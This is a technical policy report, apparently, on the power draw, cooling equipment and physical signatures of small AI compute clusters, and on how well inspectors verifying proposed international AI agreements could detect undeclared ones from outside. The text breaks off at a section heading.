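# Physical signatures of small AI clusters and the limits of detecting them from outside

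## What a small AI cluster is and why anyone would search for one

An AI cluster is a group of computers on a shared fast network that work on one AI model together. AI accelerators, which are processors built for AI such as Nvidia's H100 and B200 or Google's TPU, do most of the computing. Manufacturers commonly mount eight H100s in a server, a metal case with its own ordinary processors, power supplies and fans. Operators stack servers in tall cabinets called racks and cable the racks together. The largest clusters hold hundreds of thousands of accelerators and occupy whole campuses. A small cluster, with tens to hundreds of accelerators, can fit in a single room. It draws between about 20 kilowatts and one megawatt, as do many offices, supermarkets, cold stores and small data centers.

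Interest in finding such clusters comes from proposals for international agreements that would limit AI development. Such agreements need verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines this as the means by which one party gains confidence that another is keeping the rules, usually by catching violations. Declarations are a start, but as a United Nations brief (2025) noted, self-reporting by developers does not replace outside oversight. An inspector with a list of declared sites still has to determine whether undeclared ones exist, and may have to do so from outside the fence or from another country. Computing leaves physical traces that an outsider can measure. A cluster draws electricity, turns nearly all of it into heat, and needs equipment to carry that heat out of the building.

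### Units and terms

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step. The AI Now Institute uses FLOP for the amount of computing in a task and FLOP/s, or operations per second, for the speed of the hardware, so a training run's total is given in FLOP and a cluster's speed in FLOP/s.

Since chips differ in speed, proposals count them in H100-equivalents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the unit at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. One newer chip can count as several H100-equivalents. The unit fixes how fast a cluster computes but not how much electricity it draws. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per watt improves by about 1.6 times a year, so a cluster at a fixed legal threshold draws less power if it is built with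 newer chips.

IT power is the electricity that the servers and network equipment use. Facility power is what the whole site uses, including cooling and the losses from converting and conditioning the supply, and is what a utility meter measures. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power. A cluster with 100 kilowatts of IT power and a PUE of 1.3 has a facility power of 130 kilowatts.

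Average load is the energy used over a period divided by its hours. If the cluster in this example uses 90,000 kilowatt-hours in a 30-day month of 720 hours, its average load is 125 kilowatts. Load factor is average load divided by peak load, here 125 over 130, or 0.96. Equipment that runs day and night has a load factor near 1. An office that empties every evening might have the same 130-kilowatt peak but average only 45 kilowatts, for a load factor of about 0.35.

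A separately metered cluster is the main load on its own utility meter, so the meter's readings closely match the cluster's electricity use. A hosted cluster sits inside a larger building or plant, such as a university or a factory, and its electricity use is hidden in the host's total.

Detection means registering that a load or a heat source exists, while identification means establishing that it is an AI cluster. A utility that bills a customer for a steady 100 kilowatts has detected the load and measured it as accurately as its meter allows, but freezers and accelerators can produce the same bill. A satellite picture may show a row of cooling units on a roof without showing what they cool. For small clusters, identification is usually harder than detection, and an instrument that is excellent at detection may contribute little to identification.

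### Why small clusters matter to verification

Training a large model from scratch normally takes far more chips than adapting a finished model with further training or running it. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors can therefore concentrate on very large sites while the danger lies in models that nobody has trained yet, but may have to watch the smaller clusters that can run or modify a dangerous model once it is available for download. They also expect developers to get better at spreading one training run over many separate sites, in which case a small cluster could matter as part of a larger run. Better algorithms make small clusters more important too, by reducing the hardware needed for a given ability. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), however, limit their scheme in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* to the use of thousands of AI chips over several months, partly to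 avoid intruding on smaller activities.

### The thresholds in proposed agreements

Some of the proposed limits apply to the total computing in a training run and others to the speed of a cluster. Speed is more useful for a search from outside, because a faster cluster needs more chips, which use more electricity and give off more heat. Estimating a cluster's size from the total also requires knowing how long the run lasted.

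The lowest speed threshold is in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. It applies to any "covered chip cluster" of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Two eight-chip H100 servers equal the threshold exactly, and three in the same building exceed it. So does a pod of 32 of Google's TPU v6e chips, or a single GB200 NVL72, Nvidia's rack-sized machine with 72 newer accelerators. Chips in different rooms or buildings can still count as one cluster if they share a fast enough connection (more than 25 gigabits per second in total between machines) or work together on one job. A separate memory threshold, 1,280 gigabytes across all the accelerators, covers clusters that are slow for their size.

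An owner who crosses the line of 16 may keep the chips and go on using them for permitted work, provided they sit in a declared facility open to monitoring. Keeping them anywhere else breaks the agreement. The draft bans training that uses more than 10^24 FLOP in total for a new model, or more than 10^23 FLOP for the further training of an existing one. New runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval.

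These limits help explain the choice of 16. By the drafters' arithmetic, 16 H100s running at half their maximum speed on 8-bit numbers would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. An undeclared cluster just under the threshold could therefore reach the range that needs approval, but reaching the banned range would be impractical. The drafters also wanted to leave hobbyists alone, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. They saw the difficulty of enforcement as a reason not to set the threshold lower. They expect enforcement to be hard even at 16, though they allow that the threshold might have to fall to 8. Their timetable reflects this difficulty, with inspectors starting on clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, reaching those above 100 by day 100, and having until the second year to account for those between 16 and 100.

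*A Narrow Path*, a plan that Andrea Miotti and colleagues published in 2025, sets a higher starting threshold. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements, regulation under the plan would start at 10^17 FLOP/s and prohibition at 10^19. These speeds equal about 100 and 10,000 H100 chips. ControlAI, the campaign group behind the plan, also uses the lower figure in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, its proposal for an American regulator. Cloud providers and data centers above 10^17 FLOP/s would need a license, and licensees would have to track their hardware and know who their customers are.

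Anthony Aguirre's plan in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* (2025) sets its first speed threshold at 10^18 FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s. Chips in a fast-networked cluster of that capacity would need regular permission to keep computing from a remote "governor", which would receive data on what they were doing. The plan would ban running a model above 10^20 FLOP/s, about 100,000 H100s, or training one with more than 10^27 FLOP.

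| Proposal | Oversight begins at | In H100s | Form of oversight | Ban on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | above 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 16 | Declared site, open to monitoring | None; the bans apply to training totals |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^17 FLOP/s | about 100 | License | 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^18 FLOP/s | about 1,000 | Regular remote permission | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) |

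The conversions assume arithmetic on 16-bit numbers. An H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so if a regulator counted that speed, about 50 chips would reach 10^17 FLOP/s instead of 100. Newer accelerators reduce the number of chips further.

Under all three plans, clusters of 16 to about 1,000 H100s fall under monitoring and licensing rules, and bans on computing speed begin at ten thousand chips or more. An inspector searching for a small cluster is therefore looking for one that its owner has failed to declare or license. This is harder than searching for forbidden objects, because lawful clusters of the same size and appearance may be in the same city. The inspector's own records are valuable because they show where the declared clusters are.

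In practice, government rules have covered much larger clusters. According to Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, the 2023 American executive order on AI, since rescinded, required reports on single data centers with fast internal networks and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 FLOP/s. That is about 100,000 H100s, or about 6,000 times the threshold in the draft treaty.

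### The remote methods on offer

Most proposals for finding undeclared sites rely on the same few methods. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sets out ten methods and classes several as national technical means, an arms-control term for methods a state can use without the other side's permission. These include customs records, financial intelligence, whistleblowers and the three methods that measure a building's physical traces from a distance.

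The first way to look for a cluster is with satellite and aerial images. Commercial satellites can resolve features less than a meter across, and Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for specialized cooling units and the movement of computing equipment. Scher and Thiergart would also use images to spot the construction of data centers and their power supply. But they doubt that images can distinguish AI data centers from others, and they expect difficulty even in telling data centers from other industrial buildings. Sharper images would not necessarily make the buildings easier to identify.

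Thermal sensing uses infrared cameras to detect the heat a building gives off. Wasil and colleagues consider it especially promising because computing hardware produces a great deal of heat that is hard to mask. Scher and Thiergart add that a data center might be identifiable because its chips run and are cooled around the clock, which may keep its temperature within a narrow range all day. However, any other building with constant internal heat could show the same pattern.

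The third method is power monitoring. The investigator obtains grid data, or places instruments to measure grid activity, and looks for consumption that fits a large group of accelerators. Wasil and colleagues also propose estimating the computing done at a site from the energy it receives, then comparing the estimate with the agreed limit. This assumes that the site is a data center, since the same conversion would produce a computing estimate for a cold store. They concede that coarse measurements may catch only large violations.

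Later authors have mostly repeated the list. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include satellite surveillance (both ordinary and infrared images), five include surveillance from aircraft, and five include power monitoring. Aguirre's plan includes none of these and relies on the hardware to report its own use. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a less robust supplement to monitoring at the chips and information from staff.

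Few of these authors tried the methods on small sites, and their examples are mostly enormous. Scher and Thiergart illustrate grid analysis with 100,000 H100s, and think even a 5,000-chip site probably draws too little power to be detected this way. Scher and colleagues compare the power consumption of a site with hundreds of thousands of chips to that of a small city, point to transmission lines visible from orbit, and suggest inspecting aluminum smelters in case someone has refitted one as a data center. None of this applies to a few racks on an ordinary commercial connection. Scher and colleagues do rate each method by cluster size, and they give neither satellites nor power monitoring any role at 100 H100-equivalents or fewer, but these ratings are their own judgments, not the results of trials.

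Koopmanschap and Barten note that existing proposals list measures without assessing where they stop working as sites shrink. From published evidence, they estimate that undisguised facilities remain mostly detectable down to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. They caution that this number rests on a single open study, which shows what is possible at that size but not how small a site a more determined search could find. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents is about 600 times the size at which the draft treaty would require a declaration.

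## How much electricity a cluster draws, from one server to one megawatt

A cluster's electrical load fixes how much heat it gives off and how large a grid connection it needs, so every remote method depends on it. Anyone who knows the number and type of accelerators can estimate the load with one multiplication:

facility power = number of chips × rated server power per chip × utilization × PUE

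Rated server power per chip is the manufacturer's maximum power for a whole server divided by its number of accelerators. Utilization here means the share of that maximum that the server draws while working, though other authors use the word for the share of servers that are busy. Multiplying by power usage effectiveness (PUE) adds cooling and electrical losses.

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates the power draw of 16 H100s, the threshold in the draft treaty. An H100 chip is rated at 700 watts. Nvidia's eight-chip server, the DGX H100, is rated at 10.2 kilowatts including its other components, or about 1.28 kilowatts per chip. Parshall assumes that jobs draw about 80% of the server's rating, or roughly 1 kilowatt per chip, and that cooling adds between 30% and 110%, with 60% as the working figure. Sixteen chips then need 16 × 1 × 1.6,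 or about 26 kilowatts. That is about as much as 20 American households use, at an average of about 1.2 kilowatts each.

The same sum for larger clusters gives these figures:

| H100 chips | Servers alone, in use | Facility power with 60% for cooling | With 30% to 110% for cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kW | 26 kW | 21–34 kW |
| 100 | 100 kW | 160 kW | 130–210 kW |
| 600 | 600 kW | 960 kW | 780–1,260 kW |

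Cooling is the least certain part of the estimate. According to the research group Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating the size of large AI data centers, the biggest cloud companies need about 20% on top of IT power at peak and other operators about 40%. Google averaged 9% across its data centers in 2025. These figures are for purpose-built sites. A few racks in an ordinary building probably need a larger share, which is a reason to prefer Parshall's 60%.

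Published figures for the same number of chips differ mainly because some leave out part of this sum. Koopmanschap and Barten put 100 H100-equivalents at 100 kilowatts and 1,000 at one megawatt. This is close to what the servers draw in use, with nothing added for cooling, so a utility meter would show more. Epoch AI estimates peak capacity. It takes the full server rating, adds 14% for network switches and other equipment outside the servers, and applies its 40% overhead, which comes to about 204 kilowatts for 100 H100s. Epoch AI also reports that large sites' average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity, which would be 122 to 163 kilowatts here. Parshall's method gives 160 kilowatts, near the top of that range.

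### What measured servers draw

The 80% figure is based on measurements of real machines. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports the power draw of an eight-chip H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory while it trained an image classifier and a language model. The server's draw peaked at about 8.4 kilowatts, 18% below its rating, even with the chips almost fully busy.

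Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, combined these data with power logs from a cloud company that had run training benchmarks on up to 64 servers. The highest average among their nine workloads was 7.79 kilowatts per server, or 76% of the rating. Sixty-four servers training a version of GPT-3, an early large language model, averaged 7.67 kilowatts each. Servers training image classifiers drew less. One processed images in such small batches that its chips were only 36% busy, and it averaged 4.6 kilowatts. Sixteen chips used that lightly would need about 15 kilowatts, including cooling, instead of 26. An idle server still drew 1.8 kilowatts.

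Much of the gap between a server's rated and actual power seems to lie outside the accelerators. In a stress test by Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, 2026), H100 chips drew 696 watts, almost their full 700. Yet when the Brookhaven team stressed its server's accelerators and ordinary processors together, the whole machine peaked at 8.4 kilowatts. Parshall's figure of 1 kilowatt per chip is therefore near the upper end of an H100 server's sustained draw.

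Newer chips can also run close to their rated power. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) measured Nvidia's B200 and B300, rated at 1,000 and 1,100 watts. Both drew 92% to 97% of their ratings when running a large vision transformer, an image model built on the same principle as today's language models. They drew 36% to 80% when running three other image models. The lowest readings came from programs made up of many small operations, with the chip idle in between. These readings cover only the chip, so the figure of 80% of rated power for a whole B200 server is an assumption based on the H100.

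### Newer hardware

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that by January 2026 the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, so an undeclared cluster may well contain newer chips.

Like the DGX H100, the DGX B200 has eight chips and is air-cooled. Nvidia lists its maximum power draw as about 14.3 kilowatts. Each chip performs 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to Lenovo Press, so it is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s. One server is therefore equivalent to 18 H100s, and it draws about 18 kilowatts with cooling. It exceeds the draft treaty's speed threshold, and its 1,440 gigabytes of accelerator memory exceed the memory threshold.

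Nvidia also sells a faster version of the chip in the GB200 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack of 72 chips. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's full-spec Blackwell B200 AI GPU uses 1200W of power* puts this version at 1,200 watts and the version in ordinary servers at about 90% of the full specification. Epoch AI estimates that the rest of the machine adds 53% to the chips' power, which implies a rack rating of about 132 kilowatts. *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 5*, on the engineering blog valley.town, gives 120 to 140 kilowatts. A smaller box holds four GB200 chips, and Parshall calculates that two of these boxes would exceed 16 H100-equivalents at about 15 kilowatts, including cooling.

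Nvidia's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, was in full production in late 2026. The server maker Supermicro's plan for building with these racks, *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, provides 227 kilowatts of cooling per rack. A guide from its competitor 2CRSi, *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, lists 190 to 230 kilowatts or more for the rack and about 24 kilowatts for an eight-chip server, the HGX Rubin NVL8. Both the rack and the server need liquid cooling.

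A Rubin chip is worth about 4 H100s under the draft treaty's definition of an H100-equivalent and almost 9 under Epoch AI's. The treaty defines the unit by speed on 16-bit numbers, while Epoch AI uses 8-bit numbers because it believes most of the largest training runs now use them. Nvidia lists a Rubin chip at 4 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 17.5 × 10^15 on 8-bit numbers. Earlier generations did not raise this problem, and the two definitions give the same answer for the B200.

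The following table applies 80% utilization and a 60% cooling overhead to every machine. Where two numbers appear, the first is for 16-bit arithmetic and the second is for 8-bit.

| Machine | Rated power | H100-equivalents | Facility power | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 (8 chips) | 10.2 kW | 8 | 13 kW | 610 |
| DGX B200 (8 chips) | 14.3 kW | 18 | 18 kW | 990 |
| GB200 NVL72 (72 chips) | about 132 kW | 182 | 169 kW | 1,080 |
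| HGX Rubin NVL8 (8 chips) | about 24 kW | 32 or 71 | 31 kW | 1,050 or 2,300 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 (72 chips) | about 227 kW | 291 or 637 | 291 kW | 1,000 or 2,190 |

A 60% overhead is probably too high for the liquid-cooled machines, so one megawatt may power more of them than that figure implies. Two companies that sell them give different numbers. Supermicro fits 1,152 Rubin chips into 5 megawatts, or about 230 per megawatt. Nvidia fits 40,000 into 100 megawatts, or 400 per megawatt, using power-management software that it projects will make room for up to 40% more chips. At those densities, one megawatt of Rubin hardware would hold roughly 900 to 1,600 H100-equivalents by the treaty's definition, and 2,000 to 3,500 by Epoch AI's. Both companies' figures are for installations far larger than one megawatt, and a small site might not match them.

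Estimates of how fast computing per watt grows vary. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that it had doubled about every two years. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its data on AI supercomputers, assumes slower growth of 26% a year for future systems, or doubling every three years. In the table, computing per watt grows about 38% a year from the H100 (2022) to the Vera Rubin rack (2026) on 8-bit numbers but only 13% on 16-bit numbers, because most of Rubin's improvement is in low-precision arithmetic.

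A treaty's choice of definition therefore affects how small a load inspectors must look for. Under the 16-bit definition, a cluster at the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents still needs about 15 kilowatts with Rubin chips. If the treaty counted 8-bit speed, two Rubin chips would reach the same threshold, and the cluster would need about 7 kilowatts.

### How the load changes over time

A long training run keeps all the chips busy day and night. Power fluctuates within seconds as the chips pause to exchange results, but a meter that averages over 15 minutes smooths out most of the variation. In measurements by Newkirk and colleagues, the GPT-3 servers averaged 91% of their peak in readings taken every two seconds. A server that trained a language model for eight hours averaged 93% of its peak in five-minute readings. Over weeks, such a load is nearly flat, apart from interruptions and extra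 cooling in hot weather.

Some training draws power less steadily. When Vercellino and colleagues trained an image generator on 64 H100s, the power swung between about 12 and 48 kilowatts because training paused at intervals to produce test images. They also simulated a year at a 10-megawatt site where many users submit short training jobs. With servers busy 80% of the time on average, the simulated site had a load factor of 0.81. With servers busy 20% of the time, the load factor was 0.39 because the load depended on when users submitted jobs.

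The power used for inference, the running of a finished model, rises and falls with demand when the model answers people as they write. *The 1/W Law* (2026) gives a formula for this, based on measurements by Liang and colleagues. Under the formula, an H100 draws 43% of its rated power when it is waiting for requests and 86% when it handles many at once, and it is halfway between the two at about 18 simultaneous requests. Power levels off early, so a moderately busy server already draws close to its maximum. In the tests by Vercellino and colleagues, a server with four H100s leveled off at about 2.8 kilowatts, or 80% of its rating, at 25 requests per second.

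The same team simulated an inference site with one megawatt of rated IT power, using the daily and weekly pattern of requests to Microsoft's Azure cloud. The load rose after 9 in the morning, fell after 10 at night and was lower at weekends. Its size and shape depended heavily on how many servers were busy:

| Average share of servers busy | Average load | Peak load | Load factor |
|---|---|---|---|
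| 20% | 260 kW | 460 kW | 0.56 |
| 40% | 390 kW | 800 kW | 0.49 |
| 60% | 530 kW | 800 kW | 0.66 |
| 80% | 660 kW | 800 kW | 0.83 |

These figures leave out cooling. A load factor of 0.49 is about what Parshall gives for a typical business, so an inspector looking only for flat loads could miss a cluster that serves the public during the day.

Operators can also save up requests and process them in batches at full speed, which makes the load look much more like a training run's. *WattGPU* (2026), which analyzes measurements of 50 language models on ten types of Nvidia chip, reports that batch work pushes most chips close to their rated power whichever model they run. In those measurements, whether the work was batched or live predicted average power better than any feature of the chip or the model did.

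It is harder to establish how busy real clusters are. *From Chips to Grids*, a European policy study by interface, puts typical utilization in clusters with several clients at 30% to 40%. That figure measures how intensively clients use the hardware, whereas Epoch AI's 60% to 80% measures electricity, including what idle equipment draws. In the simulation above, a site with 20% of its servers busy still averaged 26% of its rated power. A cluster of 100 H100s serving the public with 40% of its servers busy would average roughly 80 kilowatts with cooling, half of what it would draw while training.

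### Racks and floor area

Small clusters take up little room. Parshall estimates that 20,000 H100s need at least 4,000 square meters for the equipment, or 0.2 square meters per chip, and at least another 1,000 for cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the same density for 10,000 chips, and say that 100 fit in a 12-meter container. The table uses Parshall's figure, scaled down, and four servers per rack.

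| H100-equivalents | With H100 servers | Floor area, without cooling equipment | With DGX B200 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 servers, 1 rack | about 3 m² | 1 server, 1 rack |
| 100 | 13 servers, 4 racks | about 20 m² | 6 servers, 2 racks |
| 600 | 75 servers, 19 racks | about 120 m² | 33 servers, 9 racks |

The areas are approximate, since each rack needs space around it for access. A standard rack is tall enough for four DGX B200s, which Nvidia lists at 44 centimeters each, but together they are rated at 57 kilowatts. If a room cannot supply that much power or remove that much heat in one place, the operator has to spread the servers over more racks. With two servers per rack instead of four, the 600-chip H100 cluster would fill 38 racks rather than 19.

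Rack-scale machines are far denser. Two Vera Rubin racks provide within a few percent of 600 H100-equivalents on 16-bit numbers, and one rack is enough to provide 600 on 8-bit numbers. At the utilization and cooling overhead used above, three of these racks draw about 870 kilowatts, so a cluster just under one megawatt can now fit in a single short row.

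## Cooling equipment at each size and how common it is on other buildings

Servers do almost no mechanical work, so each kilowatt of electricity they use becomes about one kilowatt of heat, as Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues explain in *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* (2025). This heat has to leave the building. The same source gives the operating range of Nvidia's DGX H100 server as 5°C to 30°C. A small room with two of these servers and no cooling would exceed 30°C within minutes.

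Engineers measure cooling capacity in tons. One ton is 3.52 kilowatts, the rate at which a ton of ice absorbs heat if it melts over 24 hours. Sixteen H100s, the draft treaty's threshold, put out about 16 kilowatts of heat and need 4.5 tons of cooling. A hundred H100s need about 28 tons, and 600 need about 170. One DGX B200 server, which crosses the threshold on its own, needs only 3.3 tons.

The whole site gives off more heat than this, equal to its facility power, because the compressors, pumps and fans also turn electricity into heat. Cooling tower makers allow for the extra heat by using a larger ton, which Epoch AI converts at 4.4 kilowatts, 25% more than the ordinary ton.

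Owners usually install more cooling capacity than they need. An older design standard from GSA, which manages American federal buildings, required at least two chillers for loads below 500 tons, each sized for 67% of the peak. Two such chillers could together remove about a third more heat than the peak load. Data centers built for high reliability typically have one or two spare cooling units. The capacity of the outdoor equipment is therefore closer to an upper limit on a building's heat than a measurement of it.

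### Cooling towers and chillers

Facilities of around 10 megawatts traditionally use water-cooled chillers with cooling towers outside. A chiller is a large refrigerator for water. Water warmed by the server rooms flows past a refrigerant, a fluid with a low boiling point, which absorbs the heat and evaporates. A compressor squeezes the vapor, which makes it hotter. In the condenser, the vapor gives up its heat and turns back into liquid. An expansion valve then lowers the liquid's pressure and temperature, and the cycle starts again.

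The condenser of a water-cooled chiller passes its heat to a second loop of water, which runs to a cooling tower on the roof or beside the building. The tower sprays the water over a filling material while a fan moves air through it. Some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest. The chillers and pumps are in a machine room, so only the towers are outdoors. A large tower removes 7 to 8 megawatts of heat, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, so a 10-megawatt site needs only a few.

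An air-cooled chiller stands entirely outdoors and uses fans to blow air across its condenser, so it needs no cooling tower. The largest model in a Schneider Electric catalogue has 18 fans and removes up to 2 megawatts of heat. At the same ratio, 600 kilowatts of servers would need five or six fans. Koopmanschap and Barten found that manufacturers' standard designs for one megawatt use air-cooled chillers and no towers. They describe the chillers as long horizontal boxes on a roof or a pad, each with a capacity of a few hundred tons. One megawatt is 284 tons of cooling, so one or two chillers would be enough.

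Towers save electricity because evaporation can cool water below the temperature of the surrounding air, so the compressor does less work. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that a water-cooled chiller removes about 7 kilowatts of heat per kilowatt of electricity. The Schneider model removes 4 when the outside air is at 35°C. The difference is about 1.1 megawatts of electricity for 10 megawatts of heat. For 100 kilowatts of heat it is 11 kilowatts, worth about $9,000 a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, even if every hour were that hot. The owner has to pay for extra pumps, a second water loop, water treatment and the water itself out of this saving. A large data center with this system can use more than 2 liters of water per kilowatt-hour of server load, and at that rate a 100-kilowatt load would use about 1.8 million liters a year.

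Some of these costs are nearly the same for a small plant as for a large one, so towers suit large loads. Koopmanschap and Barten say towers become economic at 5 to 10 megawatts. Practice in ordinary buildings suggests a lower threshold. Chicago Public Schools requires water-cooled chillers and towers in any school with a peak load above 400 tons (1.4 megawatts). California has rules for commercial towers of 150 tons (about 530 kilowatts) and up, according to Energy Code Ace, a guide to the state's building energy code. The old federal standard required air-cooled chillers only below 50 tons.

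Running around the clock should also make a cooling tower pay for itself sooner. The trade paper ACHR News compared two systems with an average load of 290 tons, about one megawatt, over 4,380 hours, or half a year. The air-cooled system used 1.20 million kilowatt-hours, and the water-cooled system used 0.63 million, including the tower's fan and pumps. If the same gap held all year, as it might for a cluster, the saving would double to about 1.1 million kilowatt-hours.

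Much larger sites sometimes have no cooling towers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues show a 48-megawatt data center, run by the company QTS, with air-cooled chillers on its roof. Microsoft cools some buildings of similar size with outside air, without chillers or towers. Schools can also have towers, so towers are a weak guide to size.

### Packaged and split air conditioners

A cluster of about 100 kilowatts does not need chilled water. An air conditioner can cool the room's air directly, using the same refrigeration cycle as a chiller. A packaged unit holds all the parts in one box, usually on the roof, and ducts connect it to the rooms below. A split system has a fan and a cold coil indoors and a condenser outdoors, with refrigerant pipes between them. Computer-room versions of the split system remove up to about 100 kilowatts of heat per unit and are common in very small data centers.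 A 600-kilowatt cluster could use six or more of these units instead of a chiller, so the equipment does not depend only on the size of the load.

Koopmanschap and Barten use the Vertiv SmartMod, a ready-made data center in a 12-meter container, as their example of a 100-kilowatt site. They write that a site this small has no noticeable external cooling, but their appendix describes two to six cooling units among the racks that release heat through condensers outside. These condensers are visible but look like those of any commercial air conditioner of the same capacity. The 28 tons of cooling needed for 100 kilowatts is not unusual either. Energy Code Ace's *4.2 Equipment Requirements* covers air-cooled packaged and split units in size classes from about 5 tons to more than 63.

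A cluster at the treaty's threshold needs 4.5 tons of cooling, about the capacity of a central air conditioner for a large house. Parshall expects that 16 chips hidden in a home would probably need a second air conditioner. One more condenser of that size would be ordinary on a shop or a small office.

### How common each type is

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) asked about cooling equipment in its 2018 Commercial Buildings Energy Consumption Survey (CBECS), a sample that represents 5.9 million buildings. In the next table, the building counts come from EIA's *Table B4. Census region and division, number of buildings, 2018* (2021), the floor areas from its *Table B7. Building size, floorspace, 2018* (2021), and the tower figures from its *Cooling towers in commercial buildings* (2024). A building can have more than one type of cooling equipment.

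| Equipment | Server load it typically suits | US commercial buildings | Share of buildings | Share of floor area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential-type central air conditioner | about 16 kW | 1,309,000 | 22% | 19% |
| Packaged unit | about 100 kW | 2,565,000 | 43% | 58% |
| Central chiller, air- or water-cooled | about 600 kW and up | 202,000 | 3% | 19% |
| Cooling tower | several megawatts | about 180,000 | 3% | 17% |

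EIA found cooling towers on 43% of buildings above 200,000 square feet (about 18,600 square meters) and on about 3% of smaller ones. The agency left the tower data out of its public file because a tower is visible from outside and could help someone identify a building in the survey. Koopmanschap and Barten use the same percentages to argue that a row of towers would be an anomaly beside a building of 2,000 square meters, roughly the size needed for 10,000 H100s.

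Cooling towers are more common on large buildings, but most buildings with towers are smaller. About 43% of the 49,000 buildings above 200,000 square feet have one, which is about 21,000 buildings, compared with 3% of the rest, or about 175,000. An inspector would therefore have about eight times as many sites to check among the smaller buildings as among the large ones. Most of these smaller buildings are probably still well above 2,000 square meters, since the average building with a tower has about 8,500.

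Chillers also become more common as buildings get larger:

| Building size (square feet) | Floor area in buildings with packaged units | Floor area in buildings with central chillers |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 or less | 40% | about 1% |
| 10,001–25,000 | 53% | 5% |
| 25,001–50,000 | 70% | 10% |
| 50,001–100,000 | 67% | 20% |
| 100,001–200,000 | 67% | 29% |
| Above 200,000 | 59% | 44% |

EIA withheld the chiller figures for the smallest buildings because the sample was too small. The 1% comes from subtracting the other size classes from the total, and it is very uncertain.

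Koopmanschap and Barten call a chiller plant on a small or mid-size commercial building unremarkable. The survey supports this for mid-size buildings but not for small ones. A cluster of 600 H100s needs about 120 square meters for its racks, so it could occupy its own building of less than 10,000 square feet (930 square meters). Few buildings of that size have a chiller, but there are 4.2 million buildings in that class, so even 1% would be 42,000. For a cluster of 100 H100s cooled by a packaged unit, the type of equipment is almost no help in detecting it.

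### What stays unusual at small size

A small cluster needs far more cooling for its floor area than other uses of a building. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that modern data centers produce more than 50 times as much heat per square foot as offices. At a ratio of 50, the 28 tons of cooling for 20 square meters of racks would cool about 1,000 square meters of offices, and the 170 tons for 600 chips would cool 6,000. A separate building of 200 square meters with 28 tons of cooling has about five times what an office of that size needs.

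The contrast is smaller when the racks occupy one room of a larger building. By the same ratio, an office of 5,000 square meters has about 140 tons of cooling. A hundred H100s would add 20% to that, and 16 would add 3%. Both additions are smaller than the one-third margin in the old federal standard, so an outsider could mistake either for ordinary spare capacity. To use the ratio, the inspector has to judge the capacity of the units, partly from pictures, and has to know what the building is for, because other uses, such as a restaurant kitchen, also need a lot of cooling for their size.

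AI clusters also need cooling at unusual times. Racks that produce 100 kilowatts of heat in a small room need nearly as much cooling in January as in July, whereas an office needs little or none on a winter night, because it loses heat through its walls and roof while the lights and computers are off. Even at the treaty's threshold, Parshall expects a home's second air conditioner to run all year.

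In cold weather, however, many cooling systems can remove heat without running their compressors by using an economizer, which cools with outside air or with water chilled by that air. According to BayREN's *Nonresidential Unitary (Packaged and Split) HVAC Systems* (2022), California requires cooling systems above 33,000 Btu per hour (2.75 tons) in commercial buildings to have either an air economizer that can supply all the design airflow from outside or a water economizer that can do all the cooling when it is 10°C outside. In the national survey, 13% of buildings had economizers, and these buildings held 35% of the floor area.

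A cluster with an air economizer, which cools servers with outside air, may run only fans on a winter night, so an idle compressor does not show that a building has no servers. The fans can still be heard, and the exhaust air is warm. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give a rule of thumb that 100 kilowatts of air-cooled servers need about 8 cubic meters of air per second. At a moderate speed of 2.5 meters per second, this flow requires an intake opening of about 3 square meters and an exhaust opening of the same size.

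Other buildings also need cooling in winter. The EIA counts 706,000 commercial buildings with walk-in refrigerators or freezers, 116,000 with a data center of some kind and 1.2 million with a server closet. Searching for cooling equipment that runs in January excludes most offices and shops but still leaves a large group of buildings.

### What liquid-cooled racks change outdoors

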